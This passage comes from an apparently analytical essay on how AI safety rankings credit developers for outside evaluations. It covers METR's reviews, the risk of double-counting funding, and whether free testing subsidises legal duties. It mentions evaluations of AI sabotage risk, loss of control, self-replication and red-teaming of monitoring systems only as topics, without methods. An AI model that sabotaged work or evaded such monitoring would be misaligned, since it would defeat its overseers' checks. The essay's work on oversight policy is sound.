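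The new answers gave the experts a reason to think less of developers that pay evaluators. In its summary of the domain, the institute describes developer-offered compensation as a constraint on evaluators' independence and cites Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples. It also criticises other companies for disclosing too little about independence, so a developer could not avoid criticism by leaving the question blank.

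Whether a developer answers the survey can affect its record as much as its testing does. In the Winter 2025 edition, xAI reported that unnamed evaluators had spent more than five weeks testing a version of Grok 4 without the usual safety training, the longest access in that edition. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, and the entry for Grok 4.1 says only that its system card does not specify any external testing. Readers can't tell from this whether xAI stopped commissioning outside tests or stopped telling the institute about them.

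Z.ai's record changed too, though it answered both surveys. In 2025 it reported tests of "general safety issues" by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under a Chinese government ministry. In 2026 it reported none for its newer model, GLM-5. This could be a real change in practice, but the institute says it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

### The missing credit for METR's reviews

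All nine developers are listed as "Not Mentioned" under independent review, but METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports three times before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic report's section on automated research and development, which covers the risk that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI.

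For the March review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials. METR assessed whether the report contained enough information and whether its analysis was rigorous (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It then wrote a second version of that review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. These reviews went beyond endorsement and look very much like the assessment of quality and interpretation that the Future of Life Institute's definition describes.

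The most likely explanation for the blank entry is that the institute limits Risk Assessment to each developer's current flagship model, which for Anthropic was Claude Opus 4.7. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that both the report and the review cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic considered Opus 4.7 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.6, so the review did not strictly apply to it.

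Such a rule makes sense because without it, a developer could have one model thoroughly examined and keep getting credit for years while releasing more dangerous models that no outsider had seen. But the rule suits tests of a model better than reviews of a report. Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months, and it may release a new model in between. It could have every report reviewed and still have a flagship model that no review covers when the institute collects its evidence.

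A review can also remain relevant after the model changes. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 had similar overall alignment properties to Opus 4.6 and treated the capability increase as too small to raise the risk meaningfully. If METR had found a serious flaw in the case for Opus 4.6, readers would have wanted to know whether Anthropic had repeated it for Opus 4.7.

The Future of Life Institute also did not apply the flagship rule consistently. Its entry for OpenAI's external testing includes METR's work on AI research and loss of control, with a note that this work was not directly about GPT-5.5. The other developers' entries under that indicator do not mention METR, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also covered Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI had described its collaboration with METR in the survey, while the other three had not mentioned METR in their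 answers about external testing.

The institute recorded earlier work on Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for another indicator, on trials of whether AI helps people cause harm, and labelled it as previous. It could have done the same for METR's reviews. Readers would then have known that no one had reviewed the evaluations for Opus 4.7 and that Anthropic had recently let outsiders review similar work.

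The wording of the definition may also have contributed. The institute asks whether a developer "commissions" a review, and METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so someone could argue that Anthropic commissioned nothing. It would be strange to withhold credit for that reason, since the institute would then reward developers for hiring reviewers and ignore those that let an unpaid reviewer read the same documents. A stronger reason to withhold full credit is that METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about risk, while the definition also calls for checking the facts and process behind individual tests. On that reading, METR's work would deserve partial credit.

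In its summary of the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute did praise Anthropic's policy for promising external reviews of risk reports. The policy requires at least one outside reviewer when a report covers sufficiently capable models and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. Anthropic expects reviewers to consider the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis, two of the headings METR used in March.

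A completed review would more naturally earn at least as much credit as a promise of one, because the promise may have conditions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. Anthropic's policy would earn the same credit whether or not the trust used that power.

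### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI rates developers' written safety policies, or safety frameworks, so its ratings deal almost entirely with promises. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's structure for its Safety Frameworks domain, which covers identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. External evaluations can count under governance, which includes independent oversight.

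A developer whose framework commits it to outside audits can therefore earn credit before any audit takes place. A government test that the framework does not provide for would presumably earn nothing, however thorough it was. In such a ranking, Anthropic would get credit for METR's reviews mainly because its policy calls for them. The cost of the reviews would make no difference, because a developer can promise an evaluation in its framework without saying who will pay for it.

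AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, aims to assess what developers do to avert catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute says it was last updated on 15 September 2025. That was six weeks before METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, so none of the three reviews could have affected it.

The institute also uses one part of AI Lab Watch's work, a list of technical safety research published by developers. The list originally ran to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The extended list has 46 publications for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta, 4 for Alibaba Cloud and none for the other four companies. Research on testing for dangerous capabilities qualifies, but system cards do not, so an external evaluation that a developer reports only in a system card adds nothing to that developer's total. This helps explain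 why OpenAI can lead the index on external testing but come third on this list.

The list comes closer to measuring work done than any of the index's external-testing indicators, but the developer's own researchers did most of that work. It also counts a small paper and a year-long project as one publication each.

### Access, work or money?

The table shows what a developer must do to earn credit under each measure, and whether paying more for external work would improve its result.

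| Measure | What earns credit | Would spending more help? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, pre-deployment testing | Giving independent evaluators deep access for a wide range of tests | Only if it led to better tests; payment itself may count against independence |
| AI Safety Index, independent review | Having outsiders check the developer's own evaluations | Only if it led to a review |
| AI Safety Index, bug bounties | Running a programme with suitable scope, rewards and rules | Higher advertised rewards might help, even if nobody wins them |
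| AI Safety Index, support for outside research | Mentoring, grants, credits and model access | Yes, at the experts' discretion |
| SaferAI's ratings | Making good commitments in a public safety framework | No |
| AI Lab Watch's research list | Publishing technical safety research | Only if it led to more publications by the developer |

In the earlier example, developers A and B had identical test results, but A paid $2 million for its tests and B got them free from a charity and a government institute. On pre-deployment testing, they would tie for the range of tests and the depth of access. B might do better on independence, because its evaluators took none of its money. A's fees would not count as support for outside research, because they paid for a service to A. If the two companies had equally good safety frameworks and published equal amounts of research, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab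 Watch's list would not distinguish between them either. A's $2 million would not put it ahead on any of these measures, and disclosing the payment could give it a slightly lower grade than B.

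## When is the same evaluation counted twice?

Developer A could report its $2 million as money paid to testing firms, and the firms could report the same $2 million as money spent on tests. Adding both reports in a ranking would give a total of $4 million, although only $2 million of testing took place. This is double-counting, which means adding the same work or money to a total more than once.

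External evaluations are easy to count twice because several parties can fairly mention the same one. In its mid-2026 progress report, for example, METR presented its *Frontier Risk Report* to donors as part of "the work you are supporting". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, so each of them could also list it among its safety efforts. All of these claims would be true, but adding them up would count the same work more than once.

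### Funders and performers

Suppose an evaluator spends $12 million in a year. A foundation provides $6 million of this, a government institute provides $3 million, and developers pay the remaining $3 million in fees. All of them publish what they spent on external evaluation.

| Who reports | Amount reported | Amount to include in a total |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | $12 million | $12 million |
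| Foundation | $6 million | None; name it as a source |
| Government institute | $3 million | None; name it as a source |
| Developers | $3 million | None; name them as a source |
| Sum | $24 million | $12 million |

The sum of the reports is double the true figure, because whoever gave each dollar reports it and the evaluator that spent it reports it again. A longer chain of funders makes the error larger. If the foundation raised its $6 million from private donors who also report their gifts, the sum rises to $30 million, although the evaluator has still done $12 million of work.

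The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR, so adding the two organisations' budgets together counts the institute's contribution twice. METR's list of funders doesn't include amounts, so a reader can't correct the total by subtracting that contribution.

The institute also buys work from outsiders. According to Contracts Finder (2025), a public register of British government contracts, the institute awarded a £2.3 million contract in October 2024 for running a fund to obtain evaluations of dangerous capabilities. If the administrator passed nearly all of this on, the institute, the administrator and the people who built the evaluations could each report almost £2.3 million, or nearly £6.9 million between them. Find a Tender, another government procurement site, has a notice for a £5 million contract to support the institute with research and evaluations, under which one body would again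 pay and another would do at least some of the work.

Pooled funds can also be counted twice. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that new partners had brought total funding for the Alignment Project to £27 million. That presumably includes some or all of the $7.5 million that OpenAI committed. OpenAI and the institute can each fairly report their own figure, but the two should not be added together. It would be worse if every partner described itself as a backer of a £27 million project and a ranking credited each one with the full amount.

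Government statisticians have dealt with double counting for decades, because research money also passes through many organisations. Their standard guide, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), recommends collecting data on research spending from the organisations that perform the research and asking them where the money came from. The performer knows best whether the money was spent on research, in which year, and who supplied it directly. An intermediary that passes money to another organisation should leave it out of its own research totals.

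Subcontracting needs one more rule. If an evaluator pays a laboratory to carry out one step of a biosecurity test, the evaluator could report the whole cost of the test and the laboratory could report nothing. The OECD gives the example of a drug company that hires a research firm to run a clinical trial. The firm pays hospitals to recruit and test patients but measures the drug's effectiveness itself, so it reports the whole cost of the trial, including the payments to hospitals, and the hospitals report nothing.

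Statisticians still collect figures from funders, but they use them for comparison and do not add them to the total. The two sets of figures rarely match, even when nobody has made a mistake. A foundation might record a three-year grant of $6 million all at once, while the evaluator spends $2 million a year. A commercial evaluator might charge $500,000 for work that costs it $400,000, so the developer's figure includes $100,000 of profit. The two sides may also classify the work differently. A developer might call a consultancy's advice on biological threats an external evaluation, while the consultancy records it as ordinary consulting.

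The OECD advises publishing such differences and explaining them where possible. This approach would suit AI evaluations. If developers reported $3 million in fees and evaluators reported receiving $2 million, the $1 million difference would be a good reason to ask both groups what they had included.

### Four developers and one assessment

The *Frontier Risk Report* is harder to account for because four developers have a claim to the same work. METR ran it as a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. It assessed each company's internal use of AI, so the report was not tied to any one model's release. Each developer gave METR access to its internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each developer, asked the developers which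 non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote a single public report.

METR has not published the cost of this assessment. Suppose that a similar assessment of developers A, B, C and D costs the evaluator $4 million. Of this, $1.6 million goes on work that serves all four, such as designing the method and writing the public report. The evaluator spends the other $2.4 million on work specific to each developer, with $1.2 million going on A, $600,000 on B, $400,000 on C and $200,000 on D. We could credit the developers in at least three ways.

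| Rule | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $1.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m | $1.0m | $4.0m |
| Shares by effort, with common costs split equally | $1.6m | $1.0m | $0.8m | $0.6m | $4.0m |
| Full credit to each | $4.0m | $4.0m | $4.0m | $4.0m | $16.0m |

Equal shares give the right total and require only the cost and the number of participants. But D gets as much credit as A, although the evaluator did six times as much individual work on A.

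Sharing by effort corrects this, but only the evaluator has the records to do it. The public version of the *Frontier Risk Report* would be little help because METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. A large share would also be hard to interpret. The evaluator may have spent longer on A because A opened more of its systems, or because A's documents were disorganized and the evaluator had to keep asking questions.

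Giving each of the four developers full credit makes the total four times too large. Full credit is natural, though, when the question is which assessments a developer has taken part in. Each of the four went through the whole process, and D's participation is no less valuable to the public because three competitors also agreed to it.

The choice of rule matters most when we compare participants with a developer that stayed out. Suppose that developer E commissions its own assessment for $2 million. E gets more credit than any of the four participants under equal shares or shares by effort, but the least if each participant gets full credit. We can't infer from either result which company put more into safety, because the evaluator's costs are not the developers' costs. In a case like the *Frontier Risk Report*, all three rules would credit developers with money that came from METR's donors.

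The OECD's rule for joint research projects avoids the problem by having each participant report what it contributed. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the developers would report the cost of providing the models and information, along with their employees' time, which METR described as "substantial effort". METR would report its own spending. We would need to split METR's costs only if we wanted to know how much scrutiny each developer received, and for that, shares by effort are the best of the three rules.

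Equal shares would give strange results under the pilot's rules, because METR let any participant leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. If D had left our imaginary assessment near the end, the equal share of each remaining developer would have risen from $1 million to about $1.33 million. A, B and C would have gained credit because a competitor was less open than they were. D would have received none, although the evaluator had already spent money examining it.

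Counting reports instead of dollars can still count the same work twice. METR lists its red-teaming of Anthropic's monitoring systems as one assessment, dated 26 March 2026, and the *Frontier Risk Report* as another, dated 19 May. They were separate projects, and a member of Anthropic's staff initiated the red-teaming. But METR used findings from the red-teaming in the later report and published some of them there for the first time. Anthropic can reasonably list both assessments, but a total of METR's work should include the three weeks the researcher spent inside Anthropic only once.

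The cost of those three weeks belongs to METR, because its researcher was carrying out METR's project. Under the OECD's rules, the cost of outside staff belongs to the host organisation when the host manages them and they are fully integrated into its research. If Anthropic had directed the work, the time would have counted as Anthropic's, and it would be hard to call the result an external evaluation.

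Greenhouse-gas reporting has a closer equivalent to full credit. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting standards, divides a company's emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what the company emits directly, scope 2 comes from generating the energy it buys, and scope 3 covers everything else in its chain of suppliers and customers. The protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* uses the example of an electrical appliance. The emissions from generating the appliance's electricity count as scope 1 for the power station, scope 2 for the person who uses the appliance, and scope 3 for both the manufacturer and the shop that sold it.

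So four parties report the same emissions, and the standards allow this on purpose because each party can reduce them in a different way. The manufacturer can make the appliance more efficient, the shop can stock better models, and the user can run it less. But nobody should add up scope 3 emissions across companies to find a region's total. Companies should also acknowledge when others may be claiming the same reduction, for instance by saying they achieved it jointly with partners.

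A developer could follow the same practice by writing that it took part in METR's assessment alongside three other developers and that METR's donors paid METR's costs. The developer could fairly claim full participation this way. In our example, "We supported a $4 million independent assessment" would also be literally true, but many readers would think the developer had paid $4 million.

### Credits under two headings

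A developer can also double-count within its own figures. Suppose it gives an evaluator API credits worth $500,000 at list price. The evaluator uses $300,000 of them to test the developer's next model and $200,000 for general research on how to run tests. The developer then reports $500,000 under external testing and $500,000 under support for outside research, for a total of $1 million.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades external testing and support for outside research in separate domains, so one gift of credits could raise a developer's grade in both. We can't tell from the published grades whether this has happened. Counting the gift in both domains might not be a mistake. If an evaluator tests a model before release and later publishes a research paper based on the same runs, the developer has both allowed a test and supported research. We can count both when ranking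 developers' practices, but must count the credits only once when ranking their spending.

The GHG Protocol is much stricter about double counting within one company's accounts than across companies. A firm that finds the same emissions under two headings should report them under one, explain where they are, and add cross-references if readers need them. In our example, the developer would report $300,000 for testing and $200,000 for research. If the evaluator had no record of the split, the developer could report the whole $500,000 under a joint heading.

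The credits may appear a third time in the evaluator's accounts. Charities sometimes record donated goods as income and then as an expense when they use them. If the evaluator does this, its total spending already includes the $500,000, so adding the developer's gift would count the credits again. If it records only cash, its total spending excludes the credits.

The OECD excludes donated equipment and materials from research spending totals because no money changes hands, but it suggests that countries may want to record their market value separately. A separate line seems right for API credits too. It would show the developer's contribution without letting a large and uncertain figure obscure the cash spending.

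### Foundations and trade bodies

Some of the money for external evaluation comes from organisations close to a developer. The largest example is the OpenAI Foundation, which has pledged to spend at least $1 billion within a year, part of it on independent testing. Even 1% of that would be $10 million, more than METR's yearly expenses in the only annual accounts available. If a ranking counted the foundation's grants as OpenAI's own spending, they could exceed all the other developer spending on external evaluation in its data.

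There is a case for counting the foundation's grants as OpenAI's safety spending, because the foundation's resources are tied to OpenAI's and a company should not look less generous merely because it gives through a charity. But the foundation can also fund disease research, or evaluators that mostly test other developers' models, and neither is spending on the safety of OpenAI's models. The same money could also be counted more than once. If the foundation gave an evaluator $10 million and OpenAI included the grant in its own figures, the foundation, OpenAI and the evaluator would together report $30 million for $10 million of work.

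The OECD treats research money that one company receives from another in the same corporate group as external funding, and lists it on a separate line in its model survey. Under the GHG Protocol, companies set their organisational boundary by ownership or control and report anything outside it separately. For a ranking of developers, control seems the better test. If OpenAI's management decides which evaluators get the foundation's money, the grants look like OpenAI's spending. Otherwise they belong on a separate line for affiliated organisations.

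The same test must apply to every developer. METR names Google as the participant in the *Frontier Risk Report*, while the Future of Life Institute grades Google DeepMind. If a grant from another part of Google counts towards Google DeepMind, a grant from the OpenAI Foundation should arguably count towards OpenAI.

An evaluation can also be counted more than once when competitors fund it through a trade body. The Frontier Model Forum partly funded the randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Suppose a trade body with five members puts $1 million of their fees, $200,000 from each, into a similar trial. If each member reports the full $1 million, the total is $5 million. If each reports its $200,000 and the trade body also reports its $1 million, the total is $2 million, still double the amount contributed. Under the OECD's rules, the laboratory running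 the trial would report it and list the trade body's $1 million as a source of funds, while each member would report its $200,000 as funding for outside work.

In practice, membership fees also pay for offices, meetings and published guidance, so members would need the trade body to tell them what share went to the trial. The scientists may also not test the models of every member that pays. A member whose model was left out has helped to fund evidence about its competitors' models and should get credit for the money, while developers whose models were in the trial should get credit for having been tested. Google should not get credit for funding the trial just because the trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

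### Totals and profiles

The OECD prefers performers' figures, but if we compared developers only by the work they perform themselves, we would leave out Developer A's $2 million, because A hired other people to do its testing. For a single organisation, the OECD allows statisticians to add the research it performs to the research it pays others to perform, which gives a more complete picture of what that organisation does. They should not add those combined figures across a whole sector, because research that one organisation pays another to perform would be counted twice.

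Suppose the developers who paid $3 million to the evaluator that spent $12 million also spend $40 million on safety work of their own. Their combined profile is $43 million, which is a fair measure of what they spent. But adding the evaluator's $12 million gives $55 million, which counts the $3 million in fees twice. The total spent on the work is $52 million, the developers' in-house $40 million plus the evaluator's $12 million.

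As in both systems, double-counting makes totals wrong, but a profile of one developer can legitimately include shared credit. Most rankings compare profiles, so they can let all four developers list the *Frontier Risk Report*. But a profile of resources should contain only what the developer itself put in. Participation in a joint assessment should be listed beside the spending figures, with the evaluator and the other participants named, because converting it into dollars would credit the developer with money that donors spent.

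Shared credit becomes harder to defend once it is worth money. The GHG Protocol allows overlapping claims in ordinary reporting, but recommends that companies agree by contract who owns a reduction in emissions when it earns credits or has a monetary value. Nobody yet pays developers for their place in a safety ranking. But if a government gave tax relief for spending on external evaluation, four developers could not each claim relief on the same $4 million, and they would have to agree in advance how much of it, if any, each had paid.

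## Does free evaluation subsidise what developers are obliged to do?

When METR's donors pay for an assessment of a developer's model, they may be subsidising the developer by paying for something it would otherwise have had to buy itself. Nothing in the example of Developers A and B required either company to have its model tested, although B's free tests look like a subsidy because A paid $2 million for the same thing. If B could have released its model untested, the charity and the government institute didn't pay for anything B had to buy, though they gave B useful feedback and the public useful information.

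A free evaluation relieves a developer of an obligation only if the developer has a duty to obtain it (duty), someone else pays for it (outside funding), and the developer would have had to pay if nobody had offered to do it for free (saving). Free work that the developer had no duty to obtain may still be a gift, and may be worth recording in a ranking, but it doesn't relieve the developer of an obligation.

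Outside funding is usually the easiest to establish, since METR and the government institutes don't charge. Whether the developer was obliged to do the work depends on the wording of laws and its own promises. Any saving depends on what the developer would have done otherwise, which is partly guesswork.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, contains the strongest duty to obtain a model evaluation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the Code accept its duties, while those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

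Besides running their own tests, signatories must ensure that qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. The Code specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people.

There are two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

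The Code doesn't mention fees for evaluators, so a signatory can meet its duty with an evaluation it doesn't pay for. But signatories must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, including computing budgets and engineering support. The free tokens and staff time a signatory provides for such an evaluation are therefore part of its duty, not a sign of generosity.

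This limits how large the subsidy can be. Suppose an evaluation costs $500,000, of which $300,000 is the evaluators' salaries and $200,000 is model use and help from the developer's engineers. The developer has to provide the $200,000 anyway, so donors or taxpayers can relieve it of at most $300,000. (The Code also lists adequate staffing among the resources, but lets developers rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that it has enough people.)

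The developer saves the $300,000 only if a qualified commercial firm would have done the work for that price, because the developer would then presumably have had to hire it. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer, and a firm with many clients would probably still qualify after taking a single fee. If no qualified firm was available, the developer could have used the exception and paid nothing. A free evaluation is therefore less likely to have saved the developer money when good evaluators are scarce.

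Whether the UK AI Security Institute's free tests of Claude Opus 4.7 did work that Anthropic was obliged to obtain depends on an exception in the Code. The institute tested for misalignment and cyber risks, which roughly match two of the Code's four risks. Anthropic, which signed the Code, considered the capability gain over Opus 4.6 too small to matter much for risk, and the Code lets a developer disregard minor gains of that kind. If the exception applied to all four risks, Anthropic had no duty to obtain outside tests, and the institute's work went beyond what was required. If it applied to none, the institute met part of Anthropic's duty for free, and Anthropic still needed outside evaluators for weapons and manipulation.

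According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft named the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, as one of the bodies that could do the independent testing. In the final version, the appendix on external evaluation says only that the office may offer support or resources to smaller companies that ask. This suggests that the drafters came to expect large developers to find evaluators, and perhaps pay them, without public help.

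Free testing may also affect which evaluators are available to hire. The European think tank interface argued that the Code should require third-party assessments by default, partly because this would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. A firm will find it hard to sell a cyber evaluation to a developer that can get a similar one free from a government. If free testing keeps commercial evaluators out of the market, more developers will be able to use the exception for those that search for an evaluator and fail to find one.

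### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model they must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators could report that and still comply.

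New York's RAISE Act is the same in this respect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Free evaluations therefore don't subsidise a legal obligation in either state.

Legislators in both states had considered going further by requiring outside audits. An analysis of the California State Assembly's *SB 53* describes amendments that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill would have made large developers retain outside auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement.

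But both laws also require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so one that promises outside tests creates a legal duty for itself. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework to have every new model tested externally, while another promises external tests "where appropriate". A government institute then tests both developers' models for free. By our conditions, the first developer may have received a subsidy, while the second has probably received a gift. Deducting subsidies from a developer's credit in a ranking would then penalise the developer that had promised more. It would be better to give credit for the promise and record separately who paid for the test.

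Illinois does require large developers to have independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three state laws with this requirement. The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later.

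The audit checks compliance and is not a model evaluation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), an earlier version of the text, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. An auditor could do all of this without running the model. So a free test by METR or CAISI would not meet the Illinois duty, although an auditor could check whether a test the developer promised took place.

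Under the amendment, a developer "may compensate" the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, which seems to allow an unpaid audit. If a charity audited a large developer for free in 2028, that would be a clearer subsidy than most of the free work developers receive now, because the audit is compulsory. The amendment has no exception for a developer that looks for an auditor and can't find one.

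NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the duty would be impossible to meet because there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. If that were still true in 2028, we could hardly say how much a free audit had saved a developer, because there would be no market price to compare it with. But a law that makes every large developer buy an audit each year gives accounting and testing firms a good reason to offer one.

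### Voluntary promises and the White House accord

Developers also make promises that no law requires. In its policy, for example, Anthropic promises outside reviews of some of its risk reports. A free METR review that fulfils this promise saves Anthropic whatever another qualified reviewer would have charged. Any reviews of other reports that METR does at Anthropic's invitation go beyond what Anthropic promised.

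On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

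METR has already done something very similar for Anthropic, one of the signatories, when a METR researcher red-teamed the company's monitoring systems. If METR did this again now, Anthropic could reasonably cite it as fulfilling the accord. It would be odd to call that a full subsidy, since nobody could make Anthropic pay for an assessment if METR declined. Still, Anthropic would have met a public commitment partly at the expense of METR's donors.

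A free government test of a model's capabilities would be less relevant to the accord, which is about whether a company's controls work. Such tests belong with an earlier initiative, a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions that the president ordered this system in June.

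| Source of the duty | Must the developer obtain an outside evaluation? | When would free work save it money? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it has signed and no exception applies | When it could have hired a qualified evaluator |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No, unless its own framework promises one | When the promise is firm enough to enforce |
| SB 315 | No, but it needs an annual compliance audit from 2028 | When the auditor works unpaid |
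| White House accord | Yes, of its controls, but only as a voluntary promise | When it would have kept the promise at its own expense |

### Does free testing replace in-house work?

Even a developer with no duty to test might do less of its own testing if outsiders test for free. To find out whether it does, we need to know how much the outside work adds to what would have happened anyway (its additionality).

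Suppose a developer plans to spend $1 million on testing a model's hacking abilities, and a government institute then offers it a free test worth $600,000. If the developer still spends $1 million, there is $1.6 million of testing, and all of the institute's work is additional. If the developer cuts its own testing by $600,000, the total stays at $1 million, and taxpayers have replaced $600,000 of the developer's money. If it cuts $200,000, the total is $1.4 million, and the public has paid $600,000 for $400,000 of extra testing. The free test could also turn up a problem that leads the developer to spend $300,000 more than it planned, bringing the total to $1.9 million.

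No developer has published its testing budget with and without free help, so we can't say which of these cases is typical. Some indirect evidence suggests that free tests add to in-house work. The Future of Life Institute recorded in 2025 that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the UK institute, gave Anthropic summaries of their early findings so that it could reproduce them and compare them with its own investigations. At Google DeepMind, which pays its testers, internal experts reviewed the outputs the testers had collected and rated how harmful they were. In both cases outside tests gave the developer's staff more to do, but we don't know how much those staff would have done without the outside tests.

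The AI Security Institute says that independent evaluations complement developers' internal ones, and that it focuses on areas where it won't duplicate work done elsewhere. As a public body, it has an obvious interest in describing its work this way. But it also asks developers for their internal evaluation results to calibrate its own tests, which would make little sense if it expected to replace the internal evaluations.

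A gap in METR's testing also provides something close to a natural experiment. In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for the ability to automate AI research, replicate without permission and commit sabotage, but it was too short-staffed to do the same for GPT-5.5. If METR's free work had been saving OpenAI from hiring someone, we might expect a new evaluator to have tested GPT-5.5. But all seven organisations that tested it had also tested GPT-5, although one of them, Irregular, was previously called Pattern Labs.

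This suggests that OpenAI would not have paid for a substitute for METR's test of GPT-5, so the test probably added to the total. The evidence is weak because METR was running a longer pilot with OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI's own staff or existing evaluators may have covered the same risks.

Some outside work replaces in-house work, as when evaluators fill gaps in a developer's own staff. Developers probably pay for most of this work, but a free evaluator could also replace in-house work in a narrow speciality. For example, a developer that can rely on a government's nuclear-weapons experts for every release has little reason to hire its own.

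Free evaluation is unlikely to displace much of the richest developers' own safety work, because it is worth little relative to their budgets. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing would hardly reorganise its safety teams because a government offered it $100,000 of free red-teaming. The same offer might determine whether a smaller developer hires a specialist.

The EU Code deals with this risk by requiring external evaluations "in addition to" internal ones. A signatory that cut its own tests below the Code's standard because outsiders were testing for free would breach the Code.

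### Reasons not to call it a subsidy

Governments have their own reasons to pay for testing models, such as finding out whether a model could help terrorists, so their institutes don't test mainly as a favour to developers. The AI Security Institute works to inform governments, and it repeats evaluations over time so that ministers can track how capabilities change. It also tests models after their release, when the developer may have no further use for the results.

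This is a good argument about the purpose of the work, but whether the work is a subsidy depends on its effect. If the institute's test also fulfils a developer's duty under the EU Code, and a commercial firm would have charged $300,000 for an equivalent, the developer has saved $300,000 whatever the institute's motives were. The argument is much stronger for tests that rely on secret intelligence, because no firm could have sold the developer an equivalent and so the developer has saved nothing.

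METR's research can be defended on different grounds, because much of it is a public good. Anyone can use the findings, and one person's use leaves no less for others. No single developer would have commissioned the *Frontier Risk Report* on itself and three competitors. METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete are useful to governments, journalists and rival developers, so the developer whose model is being measured gets only a small part of the benefit. Donors have to pay for such work because nobody else has enough reason to.

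But METR also reviews individual developers' risk reports, where the developer gets much more of the benefit. The developer might have needed that review under the EU Code or Anthropic's own policy. We should apply the three conditions to each piece of METR's work instead of deciding whether METR as a whole subsidises developers.

Donors may also pay for evaluations because they want evaluators who don't depend on the companies they evaluate. In that case the developer saves money as a side effect, which is no reason to give it less credit for taking part.

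### When companies pay the public examiner

A levy can make developers bear the cost without letting them choose the evaluator or pay it directly. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged companies for reviewing new medicines since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies pay a fee with most applications and a yearly fee for products on the market. In recent years, industry fees have covered roughly two-thirds of the cost of the agency's human-drug programme, and taxpayers the rest.

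The companies also pay for their own clinical trials, which their fees do not replace. The agency mostly examines the evidence they submit, so its work is more like METR's reviews of risk reports than like the UK institute's tests.

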